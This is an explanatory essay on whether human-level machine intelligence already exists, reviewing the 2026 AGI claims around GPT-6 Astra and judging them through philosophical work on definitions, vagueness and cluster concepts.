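# Whether human-level machine intelligence exists yet, and how to judge that without a definition of intelligence

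## The question and how it came to be disputed

Human-level machine intelligence, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a machine's ability to do roughly the range of cognitive tasks that people can do, about as well as people do them. Researchers disagree about which tasks belong in that range and which people set the standard. For decades this disagreement hardly mattered, because no machine came close by any interpretation. It began to matter in 2026, when a group of academics, the president of OpenAI (the company that makes ChatGPT) and the chief executive of Nvidia (which supplies many of the industry's chips) said that AGI had arrived or was arriving, and other researchers replied that it had not.

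### What a forecast takes for granted

Public argument about AGI has mostly been about when it will arrive. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as writing that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, as saying that the milestone could come as early as 2026. Both were describing a future event. Anyone who gives a probability that AGI will arrive by 2030 or 2040 is also assuming that it does not exist yet, usually without arguing for that assumption.

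That judgement affects the numbers. Let T be the date on which the first human-level machine appears, and let p be the probability that T is already past. The probability that T falls before some later date t is then

P(T ≤ t) = p + (1 − p) × P(T ≤ t, given that T is not yet past).

Forecasters normally set p at zero and report only the last term. Suppose the last term is 40% for the end of 2030. The forecast is then 40% if p is zero, but 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40, or 58%, if p is 30%, even though the expected pace of research is the same. Forecasts that extend a trend depend on the present in a similar way. They need a starting point, a rate of progress and a threshold, and a forecaster who misjudges how far today's systems are from the threshold will get the date wrong however carefully they measure the rate.

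### Breadth, level and the thing under test

Breadth is the number of kinds of task that a system can handle, and level is how well it handles them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, gives the pocket calculator as an example of a machine that is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, were general but barely articulate. Human-level intelligence requires both breadth and a sufficient level. A system's level can also vary wildly from task to task. A machine that outdoes specialists at mathematics but loses to a child at something easy has no single level, so two people could agree about all its results and still disagree about whether it is human-level.

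Superintelligence is ability far above that of the best humans in nearly every domain. Windows Central reports that Altman has suggested defining it as a system that would do a better job as US president, or as head of a major company or a very large laboratory, than any person could even with AI's help. Human-level intelligence does not require this, but people often confuse the two. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or else something about consciousness or a soul.

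Sceptics can also raise the standard. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, describes a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. She presents the list as a concrete account of what a well-educated adult can do. It includes mastering a new video game within hours, which plenty of adults manage, and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which hardly any adult could do.

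Four terms describe what people test and how. A model is the trained program, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as text or an image, into an output. A harness is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act during a test. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, taking actions such as running code or clicking through a website and responding to the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

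A benchmark score can depend on the harness as well as the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next, according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) by the AGI Society, a body of researchers in the field. The society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model had generated the proposed proof, and that Astra's role was to formalise and check it. The proof was still under independent scrutiny when the society wrote.

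### From obvious absence to open dispute

In the 1990s, the idea that anyone might soon build a generally intelligent machine was almost disreputable. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who rallied around the term AGI, told Musser that people thought you were "a nutcase" for even talking about real thinking machines. When machines beat people at chess and later at Go, the field changed its criteria for human-level intelligence so that machines still fell short. This may have been bad faith, or people may have learned that chess took less general intelligence than they had supposed. Either way, the conclusion that AGI did not exist was never in doubt.

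Serious claims that human-level machine intelligence had arrived began in 2023. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft reported experiments with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and suggested that one could reasonably see it as an early, still incomplete AGI. Later that year, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig published an essay declaring, without that qualification, that AGI was already here. According to Musser's summary, they based their claim on language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

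Agüera y Arcas has since given Musser a reason to think that learning language in particular makes a system general. Predicting the next word of any text requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters the task acquires much wider abilities. But language does not work like this in people, since patients who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage may still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between linguistic and reasoning abilities. If he is right, this supports a claim about breadth, but it does not show how well the models of 2023 did the many things they could attempt.

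These were minority positions, and the heads of the leading companies still spoke of AGI as a future development. In February 2026 four academics, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in a *Nature* comment that current systems already had human-level intelligence. The next month Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said "We've achieved AGI" on Lex Fridman's podcast, using the ability to create a billion-dollar company as his standard. Fortune's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026) added that nobody could agree on what AGI meant.

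Altman told *Forbes* that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", but a few days later he said he had meant this as a spiritual statement, not a literal one, according to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. He said literal AGI would still take a lot of "medium-sized breakthroughs".

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, at first to a limited set of organisations. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked the arrival of AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman thought the new era could begin with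 computer use, a model's ability to operate ordinary software much as a person does.

Before the announcement, he had been vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and recalled that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise. He now thought most people's threshold would fall between the company's previous model and its next one.

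On 6 September Huang dropped his earlier hedging and wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He congratulated OpenAI and noted that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, where Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre, "the birthplace of AGI". OpenAI's official account had not used the term. On the same day as Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay that called for extreme caution and predicted voluntary slowdowns.

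Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes the reply. On launch day, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus had called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance, but he denied that success on ARC-AGI was proof of AGI and predicted many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

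Marcus was right that Huang gave no definition. Huang's post did not even repeat the billion-dollar test from March. It is less clear whether Brockman had a definition. The Next Web took him to be using one from OpenAI, systems generally smarter than humans, but the AGI Society found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman's Stratechery interview supports the society's reading. The closest he comes to a criterion there is a system that can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, and he does not say how much learning would be enough.

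Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. He did, because Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026 and sells it chips. As The Next Web says, this does not make the claim false. But Huang's post offered little support for the claim beyond his own authority, so readers cannot set his motives aside. Marcus is not entirely disinterested either, since he has a bet with Brundage on whether AI will manage their ten tasks.

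Other reactions came quickly, and those who said no gave different reasons. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He was making a prediction within days of the launch, not reporting a failure. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", and described asking GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists from one music service to another. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Because this was a different model, the episode is weak evidence about Astra.

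Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected to how the models learn, telling Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet first. Goertzel's doubt was about the lack of a creative spark. He had been using Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, but faster, which taken alone would fit a human-level machine rather well.

By contrast, Forrester, a research and advisory firm, declared that AGI was here but "barely competent". Unlike Huang or Brockman, it could point to criteria it had published, in August 2025. But the lowest stage in those criteria requires only effective work within a specific domain under close supervision, which omits much of what "general" means.

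On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%. Halperin considers share prices a poor signal and prefers real interest rates, which should rise by about one percentage point for every extra point of expected growth. Astra hardly moved them. He also cited work by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields have on average fallen around major model releases. But this is evidence about expected growth, which a human-level machine might not raise if it were expensive to run or slow to spread through the economy.

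### Three separate questions

Much of this dispute conflates three questions. The first is what "AGI" means. The second is what a particular system can do, how well, and in which harness. The third is how anyone could find out whether those abilities amount to human-level intelligence.

Agüera y Arcas and Bach differ mainly over what "intelligence" means. One looks for generality and the other for efficient learning, so they could agree on what every model has done and still disagree. Walsh's wager is about what the machine can do, so someone could settle it by finding a task that an eight-year-old can do and the machine can't, without first agreeing on a definition of intelligence.

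The question about evidence is the easiest to overlook. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she did not believe Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition or measure was stable enough to judge it against. If she is right about the measures, nobody can establish that Astra is human-level, but nobody can establish that it falls short either, because a denial also needs a standard. A definition would not be enough on its own. Marcus complained on launch day that enthusiasts had received early access to Astra and sceptics had not, and said that the key question, how robust its abilities were, was still open. Two people with the same definition and the same benchmark table could disagree about robustness, and only further testing would show which of them was right.

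## Whether a case can be judged without a definition

Rebecca Johnson complained that no definition was stable enough to judge Astra by. Her complaint leads to a broader one, that nobody can say machines lack human-level intelligence until someone has defined intelligence. This argument assumes that people have not agreed on a definition of intelligence and that nobody can know whether a word applies to a thing without being able to define the word. If both assumptions are true, nobody knows whether any machine has reached the human level.

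This argument proves too much, because it applies to a pocket calculator and a toaster as well as to GPT-6 Astra. If anyone knows that a calculator falls short of human-level intelligence, one of the premises must be false. People clearly do disagree about the definition, so the false premise would be that a case can't be judged without one. That premise is very old, and philosophers have argued about it for decades under the name of the Socratic fallacy.

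### The Socratic fallacy

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, the title character is prosecuting his father over the death of a hired labourer and is certain that this is pious. Socrates asks him what piety is. Euthyphro replies that it is what he is doing now, but Socrates rejects the answer because he wanted to know what all pious actions have in common. In Plato's *Hippias Major*, Socrates recalls praising some parts of speeches and finding fault with others when a man interrupted to ask how he could tell which were fine if he couldn't say what the fine is. Socrates had no answer and went away angry with himself.

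In 1966 the British philosopher Peter Geach accused Socrates of a mistake. Wolfsdorf, in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, quotes the two assumptions that Geach found in the dialogues. In substance they are:

- (A) To know that you are applying a term correctly, you must be able to give a general criterion for it.
- (B) Examples of things the term applies to are no use for finding out what it means.

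Geach thought that B followed from A. Suppose you accept A and study intelligent things to find a criterion of intelligence. You don't need the examples if you already have the criterion, and if you lack it, then by A you don't know that any of them is genuine, so you can't safely generalise from them. *The "Socratic Fallacy" and the Priority of Controversy* (Green, 2023) compares this to a person blind from birth trying to work out what redness is from a list of things other people have called red. Anyone who accepts both assumptions can neither judge cases without a definition nor reach a definition through cases.

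Geach answered that A is false. "We know heaps of things without being able to define the terms" we use to express them, he wrote, and a set of examples sometimes explains a word better than a formal definition would. But he held that people in a discussion must broadly agree on either examples or a criterion. They can then look for a criterion that fits the examples, or test examples against the criterion. If they agree on neither, they cannot tell whether they mean the same thing by the word, and they will learn from the discussion only by luck.

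One of Geach's illustrations was about machines. Someone says that machines are not even alive, still less able to think and reason, and is challenged to define "alive". *Definição em Sócrates e a crítica de Geach* (Borges, 2018) quotes the passage, in which Geach calls the challenge a clear example of the fallacy. Both claims about machines were fairly safe in 1966. The claim about life still is, but the claim about thinking would now start an argument in most groups. That is because the machines have changed, not because anyone has lost a definition of thinking.

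Borges complains that Geach never showed A to be false in every context. He grants that asking for a definition of "alive" can be called idle, because ordinary usage is enough to understand a remark that uses the word. But Geach had also mocked a philosopher who refused to accept that a proper name is a word without a rigorous definition of "word". Borges thinks it can be reasonable to ask for the definition first in a technical dispute like that one.

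### How much of the demand survives

Prior (1998), in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, defends Socrates by looking at what Plato meant by knowledge. Plato's word *episteme* implies that the knower can give an account, or explanation, of the thing known. Someone who cannot say what makes an action pious does not have *episteme* that it is pious, so in this sense of "know", A is unobjectionable. But B does not follow, because you can use an example without knowing that it is genuine. In a passage that Wolfsdorf quotes, Prior describes this as the normal way to classify anything. You collect supposed examples, look for a criterion, and then use the criterion to exclude the ones that aren't genuine. At the start you need only reasonable confidence that some of the examples are genuine. People who thought that whales were fish could still study fish, and eventually find out that whales are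 not fish.

If Prior is right about Plato, the objection about machines shows only that nobody knows, in the exacting sense of *episteme*, that a calculator lacks human-level intelligence. A forecaster needs just a probability that a human-level machine already exists, and could have put it near zero in 1975 without any account of intelligence.

Wolfsdorf takes the demand for definitions more seriously. He argues, against several other scholars, that in some dialogues Socrates does hold that if you do not know what a virtue is, you cannot know whether anything is an instance of it, or anything else of ethical substance about it. Socrates' remarks to Euthyphro explain why the claim is limited to ethics. He says people can settle disagreements about numbers by arithmetic, and about size or weight by measuring or weighing, but have no such procedure for disagreements about right and wrong, which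 are the ones that make them enemies. Wolfsdorf thinks Socrates wanted definitions to supply the missing standard.

He also grants Prior that one can inquire from beliefs instead of knowledge, but he thinks Geach's real worry remains. A scientist who generalises from a sample can tolerate a few false examples if most are genuine, but Socrates never has such a sample. By Wolfsdorf's count, Socrates and his companions consider 25 definitions in six dialogues, and Socrates lists several examples and asks what they share only once, while discussing courage. Mostly he tests a definition against conditions he thinks it must meet, such as the condition that courage must be something beautiful, and he rarely defends them. Some arguments about AGI use the same method. Joscha Bach's objection to how the models learn depends on a condition of this kind, so it will not persuade anyone who rejects the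 condition.

In his master's thesis, Green denies that Socrates ever held A. Socrates calls horsemen and heavily armed foot soldiers warriors without defining "warrior". In the dialogue *Laches*, he defines speed within a few lines, but nobody manages to define courage in the rest of the conversation. Green argues that Socrates asks for a definition when people dispute whether something is, say, pious or courageous, and no measurement would obviously settle it. He calls this the Principle of Controversy, and it is a rule for conducting an inquiry, not a general limit on what people can know. It fits Euthyphro's case well, since prosecuting one's own father was scandalous and Euthyphro claimed to know better than everyone else.

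Scholars have not settled which principle Socrates held. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works* finds no text that clearly commits him to the strong one, and offers a charitable reading in which only experts need definitions. Which principle is true matters more for judging machines, and Green's is far more plausible than A. It allows anyone to dismiss the calculator without a definition, and it explains why asking for one was pedantic in 1997 and reasonable in 2026.

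People can disagree about a machine without disagreeing about what a word means, because they may not know the same facts. Toby Walsh's wager about eight-year-olds is closer to Socrates' disputes about weight, which can be settled by weighing, than to his disputes about piety. A controversy also doesn't always show that a case is unclear, since a chief executive can start one with a post on X.

### Starting from cases or from criteria

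Geach's puzzle resembles a wider one about knowledge, which Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, called one of the most important and difficult in philosophy. We want to know what we know and how to decide whether we know something, but answering either question seems to require already having an answer to the other. Chisholm borrows Descartes's illustration of sorting good apples from bad. This is easy because we can already recognise a good apple by its look, feel and taste. To sort beliefs, we first need a good method. The obvious way to tell whether a method is good is to check that it keeps the good beliefs, but to do that we must already know which beliefs are good.

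A sceptic concludes that neither question has an answer. Methodists, as Chisholm calls them, begin with a criterion and accept whatever it implies about particular cases, while his particularists begin with cases they are sure of and work out criteria from them. Chisholm sides with the particularists. He objects that a sweeping criterion adopted before looking at any cases is arbitrary and may rule out good cases along with bad ones. David Hume's criterion, which tied all knowledge of fact to sensation, left him unable to say whether physical objects exist. G. E. Moore responded to that sort of philosophy by raising his hand, saying that he knew very well it was a hand, and rejecting any theory that implied he didn't.

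The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* mentions a moral version of this puzzle, which asks which actions are right and what the criteria of right action are. The same puzzle can arise about intelligence, where we can ask which systems have human-level intelligence and what the test for it is. If we read Huang's billion-dollar test of March 2026 as a requirement, almost no human being has human-level intelligence. People would reject the test because of that result, without needing a better definition. Clear cases can also show that a test is too weak. Forrester's lowest stage covers work in a single domain, so a good chess computer arguably passes it. Any acceptable definition has to include ordinary adults and exclude calculators, so cases can correct definitions as well as the other way round.

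Chisholm admitted that particularists cannot give a reason for their starting cases without relying on something other than the cases. His main argument for particularism was that we do know many things, which is what a sceptic denies. He thought that every response begged the question, including his own, but that his was the least bad because it at least allowed people to make progress. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative called reflective equilibrium, in which one starts with a mixture of beliefs and intuitions and revises any of them until they fit together as well as possible.

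That suits the question about machines better, because verdicts on cases can be wrong even when nearly everyone shares them. Wolfsdorf points out that most Greeks would have counted harming one's enemies as an example of justice, and that Socrates argued it was not. People who have only ever met stupid machines may likewise go on calling machines stupid out of habit. To guard against this, a verdict should come with reasons that someone else can check. "It can't follow a sentence of English" can be tested, but "it's only a machine" could be said of any machine, whatever its abilities.

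### Words with blurred edges

People can apply a word correctly without being able to define it. Ludwig Wittgenstein's explanation was that many words were never based on a definition. In remarks quoted in *Family Games*, he tells the reader to look at board games, card games, ball games and athletic games instead of assuming that they must share some feature. The reader will find a network of overlapping similarities. Wittgenstein called these family resemblances because members of a family resemble each other in the same way, some in build, others in gait or eye colour.

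In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) says that we explain what a game is by giving examples and intending people to take them in a particular way. He does not consider this a poor substitute for a definition, since people can misunderstand definitions too. "Stand roughly there" is a good instruction even though the speaker has drawn no boundary. He also says that, although it would be odd to know the height of Mont Blanc and be unable to say it, someone can know how a clarinet sounds without being able to put it into words.

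In *Family Resemblances* (1975), the psychologists Rosch and Mervis applied this idea to how people form categories. They analysed everyday categories such as fruit and vehicles, and found that sufficient resemblance, rather than a set of defining features, held the members together.

If "intelligence" works like "game", people could use it correctly without ever defining it, by noticing how cases resemble one another. But they would still need to judge how much resemblance is enough. A language model resembles a well-read person in far more ways than a calculator resembles an accountant. Wittgenstein saw that people may not know how to apply ordinary words in strange circumstances. He imagines a chair that vanishes when he goes to fetch it, reappears so that he can touch it, and then vanishes again. We have no rules for saying whether that is a chair, and we don't normally need them because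 chairs don't usually behave this way. A machine that excels at mathematics and fails at something trivial is about as strange, and people have had little practice in talking about one.

Wittgenstein says he could not accept a sharp boundary drawn by someone else as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he had not wanted to draw one at all. The other person's concept would be similar to his but not the same. By this reasoning, a definition precise enough to settle whether Astra is human-level would be partly a decision about how to use the term from now on.

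### Four machines

Charles De Koninck, in *The Lifeless World of Biology*, advises anyone who wants to define life to begin with horses. He thinks we can be reasonably sure of the difference between a live Socrates and a dead one, but much less sure whether some obscure speck is a plant or not alive at all. A live horse is a clear case, meaning that competent users of the word "alive" agree on how to classify it. The speck is a borderline case if they would still disagree after learning all the facts about it. Four machines show how the question of human-level intelligence moved from clear cases to borderline ones.

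A pocket calculator is clearly not human-level. It beats nearly everyone at arithmetic, but it can't follow a sentence, plan a meal or learn a card game. To judge this, one must understand that human-level intelligence covers much more than arithmetic. Someone could understand that small part of a definition without being able to supply the rest. Under Geach's assumption A, they would need much more, a general criterion for human-level intelligence.

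In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by searching up to 200 million positions a second. Some people had treated mastery of chess as a mark of general intelligence, and anyone who held strictly to that criterion would have had to conclude that human-level machines had arrived. It was far more reasonable to give up the criterion, because Deep Blue couldn't play draughts or answer a question about the weather. The change was justified, although critics call this moving the goalposts, because anyone could see that the machine could do almost nothing besides play chess.

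OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was harder to dismiss as narrow because it could continue a text on almost any subject, sometimes fluently for several paragraphs. But it could take account of only the last several hundred words, it repeated itself and changed topic for no reason, and OpenAI reported that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. People might well have needed a definition of intelligence to settle whether GPT-2 had any at all, but they didn't need one to judge whether it was intelligent at the human level. That judgment is a comparison with humans, and people can make some comparisons without defining what they are comparing. For example, shopkeepers could tell which of two sacks was heavier long before physicists had a theory of mass.

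Intelligence is harder to compare than weight because it involves many abilities, and a machine can win at some and lose at others. A simplified example shows when this matters. Imagine 20 kinds of cognitive task, each given a weight according to its importance, and suppose that whichever side wins a task collects its weight. A machine that wins one task and loses 19 comes out ahead only if that single task has more than half the total weight. Nobody thinks arithmetic or chess matters that much, so people with very different ideas of intelligence all reach the same verdict. Now take a machine that wins 12 tasks and loses eight. If the tasks count equally it is ahead by 12 to eight, but if each of the eight counts double it is behind by 16 to 12. The verdict now depends on the weights, which are part of what a definition of intelligence would have to supply. (Some philosophers handle vague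 words in a more formal way, by comparing the verdicts of all the acceptable definitions.)

GPT-6 Astra is much closer to the second kind of machine. Its scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that nobody can dismiss it as they dismissed GPT-2. Some of the disagreement about it in September 2026 was about facts. If testers found that it regularly failed at a wide range of things children can do, it might turn out to be a clear case after all, and again nobody would have needed a definition. But testing could not settle other parts of the disagreement, such as Bach's objection and Ben Goertzel's doubt about a creative spark. The philosopher W. B. Gallie held that some concepts by their nature invite endless dispute, and "intelligence" may be one of them.

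Everyone agrees that many machines are not human-level, but the only agreed cases of human-level intelligence are people. People learn from a few examples, have bodies, get tired and forget things, and the agreed cases alone don't show which of these features a machine would have to share. This wasn't a problem while machines were unlike people in almost every way that could matter. With Astra, Geach's condition is only partly met, because the two sides agree about calculators and people but not about anything in between, and they share no criterion for deciding those cases.

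People could still make progress without a complete definition of intelligence. *Philosophical Investigations* treats an explanation as something that removes a particular misunderstanding, not every imaginable one. If two people disagree about Astra only because one of them thinks a human-level system must keep learning on the job, they need to settle that point and can leave the rest of the definition blank. Adding up scores is unlikely to settle it. In the 20-task example, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, but someone who thinks learning on the job is indispensable will not accept high mathematics scores as a substitute.

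## Ruling a system out by a requirement it does not meet

Someone who thinks a human-level system must keep learning on the job can rule out Astra without defining intelligence, because Astra does not learn in a lasting way. The same argument works with any other feature a system lacks, as long as people agree that nothing can be human-level without it.

Logicians call such a requirement a necessary condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) gives the example of Nellie, who has a trunk if she is an elephant. Anyone who sees that Nellie has no trunk can conclude that she isn't an elephant, even if they don't know what else an elephant must have. Seeing a trunk wouldn't prove that she is an elephant, since tapirs have a sort of trunk too.

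It is easier to show that a system is not human-level than to show that it is. To show that it is, you must show that it meets every requirement, or that it meets a condition that is enough by itself. Suppose there are ten requirements, and testing has left you 95% sure that the system meets each one, independently of the rest. The probability that it meets all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. To show that it is not human-level, you need only one clear failure. People whose definitions differ on nine points can still agree that the system is not human-level if they share the tenth, but they need good reason to think both that the tenth is required and that the system doesn't meet it.

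Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus use this argument in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, against the *Nature* comment by Eddy Keming Chen and his three co-authors. They take AGI to require robustness across environments, reliable performance in new situations and autonomous pursuit of goals. They say language models lack persistent goals and depend heavily on people to set their tasks and correct their work. They argue for these requirements from history, citing Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. That definition supports the robustness requirement well, but is weaker support for requiring a system to have its own goals, because an agent can achieve goals that somebody else has set.

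### Verdicts that hold on every acceptable definition

People may not agree on even one requirement. A stronger form of the argument avoids this problem by borrowing from supervaluationism, a theory of vague words. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine (1975) held roughly that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every way of making it completely precise, and false if it is false on every way. Wherever we draw the line between bald and not bald, Yul Brynner is bald and Mick Jagger isn't. Herbert, an imaginary man with thinning hair, is bald on some ways of drawing the line but not others, so "Herbert is bald" is neither true nor false.

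We can safely call a system human-level if it satisfies every acceptable definition of "human-level", and safely deny that it is human-level if it fails every one. If it satisfies some and fails others, the definitions don't settle the question. A system fails every definition if they all share a requirement it doesn't meet. It can also fail different definitions for different reasons, and the denial is just as safe if it fails them all.

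Here are three simplified definitions:

- A: the system can do nearly all the intellectual tasks that an ordinary adult can do, when someone asks it to.
- B: it satisfies A and also keeps what it learns from experience.
- C: it satisfies A and also forms and pursues goals of its own.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes OpenAI's published definition, which includes the phrase "highly autonomous systems" and so is closer to C than to A.

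Three example systems are GPT-2, an imaginary oracle, and Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*. The oracle satisfies A but remembers nothing from one question to the next and never acts unprompted. Chen and his co-authors compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, in a passage that a commenter quotes in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion of their article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Data learns from experience and has ambitions.

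| System | Definition A | Definition B | Definition C | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | No | No | Safely not human-level |
| Imaginary oracle | Yes | No | No | Unsettled |
| Commander Data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Safely human-level |

GPT-2 fails all three definitions because each includes A. If only B and C were acceptable, the oracle could also be safely ruled out, because supporters of B would reject it over its memory and supporters of C over its lack of goals.

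Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, found a similar split over a more realistic claim, that the systems of 2024 and 2025 were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult at many tasks. Of five families of definition, only the one that counts task performance could support the claim. Three did not support it, and the economic family was inconclusive because there was no evidence that the systems had replaced human labour on a large scale. Even so, it isn't safe to deny that the systems were AGI if the task-performance family is acceptable.

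Some claims about an unsettled case are still clearly true or false. Fine imagines a blob on the border between pink and red. It is indefinite whether the blob is pink or whether it is red, but "the blob is pink and red" is plainly false, because the blob can't be on both sides of the boundary, wherever we put it. Similarly, "if the oracle is human-level, so is Data" is true on all three definitions. People who disagree about the oracle can accept that, provided they apply the same definition to both the oracle and Data.

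Under supervaluationism, proving that a statement is not true doesn't prove that it is false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out. A sceptic who shows that the oracle fails definition B has therefore shown that it isn't safely human-level, but not that it is safely not human-level. Subvaluationism, a rival theory, counts a statement as true if it is true on at least one way of making it precise, so the oracle would both be and not be human-level. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophy blog's reply to Chen and his co-authors, comes close to this view. It describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities" and suggests that the answer to their question may be yes in one sense and no in another.

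### Who decides which definitions are acceptable

An obvious objection is that the safe verdicts depend on which definitions are in D. If A is not acceptable, the oracle is safely ruled out, and if A is the only acceptable definition, the oracle is safely human-level. Adding a definition to D can remove a safe verdict but can never create one. Every verdict is therefore trivially safe for someone who accepts only their own definition.

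Fine doesn't solve this problem. He requires a way of sharpening a word to fit its intuitive meaning, but officially he treats "admissible" as a basic notion and doesn't define it. The clear cases help only a little, because A, B and C all classify calculators and ordinary adults correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says we judge ways of sharpening a word by their simplicity, fruitfulness and how much existing usage they preserve. These considerations can conflict, and "acceptable" has borderline cases of its own.

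Chen and his co-authors accept something like A. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors reply that such definitions weaken a term that has always implied flexibility in unfamiliar situations. Their account of the term's history gives a reason to reject a version of A that counts only success on familiar tests. It is a weak reason to reject A itself, because A covers nearly all the tasks an adult can do, including many that nobody has prepared for.

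Supervaluationism also faces the difficulty that it is a theory of vagueness, and "AGI" may be ambiguous instead. A vague word has one meaning with blurred edges, whereas an ambiguous word has several meanings. Aguilera Briones says that three of the most cited recent proposals are three different quantities rather than three estimates of one. If that is right, some philosophers would object to calling a sentence about AGI true merely because it is true in every sense of the word. This objection hardly matters for a safe verdict, since the speaker has said something true whichever sense they meant. It does matter for the oracle, because you can clear up an ambiguity by asking the speaker which sense they meant, but you can't settle a vague question, such as whether Herbert is bald, in that way.

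### When no single feature is required

The argument from one requirement fails if human-level intelligence is a cluster concept, which applies to anything that has enough of the features on a list, even if it lacks some. The philosopher Berys Gaut thinks art is a cluster concept, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Art* (2007) gives his list of ten properties, which include being original, expressing emotion and showing a high degree of skill. On his view, a work can lack any one of them and still be art. Similarly, if any seven of ten features were enough to make a system human-level, a system could lack three and still qualify, so lacking one feature would not be enough to rule it out.

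There is some reason to think intelligence works like this. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) suggests that it may be a family of loosely related abilities, shaped partly by culture and development. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues asked 303 researchers which of ten criteria were relevant to their use of the word. About 86% chose generalisation, 83% adaptability, 83% reasoning and 79% the acquisition of knowledge and skills, but only 23% chose being situated in a physical environment. These figures are upper limits on how many consider each feature necessary, because anyone who thinks a feature is necessary should also think it relevant. Not everyone chose even generalisation, which is consistent with intelligence being a cluster, but also with each researcher having a strict list of requirements and disagreeing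 with the others about what belongs on it. The survey was also about intelligence, not human-level intelligence, which may demand more.

A cluster concept still sets a kind of requirement. Helliwell explains in *AI and the Cluster Account of Art* that, for Gaut, an object with none of the properties can't be art. Gaut's critics say his account is really a long definition made of alternatives. In the seven-of-ten example, a system must have at least one of the 120 possible sets of seven features. So a sceptic can still rule a system out, but has to find four missing features instead of one.

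Some concepts fall between these two extremes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, describe a way of combining scores in which great incompetence at an important kind of task keeps the total low, however good the system is at something else. Suppose a system scores 0.9 on nine kinds of task and zero on the tenth. Its ordinary average is 0.81, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is zero. If the tenth score rises to just 0.1, the two averages become 0.82 and 0.72. A total failure at one kind of task therefore reduces the geometric mean to zero, while a near-total failure only lowers it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any exact formula of this sort is arbitrary, because an equally plausible one will always give a very different result.

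### Trying the requirements on people

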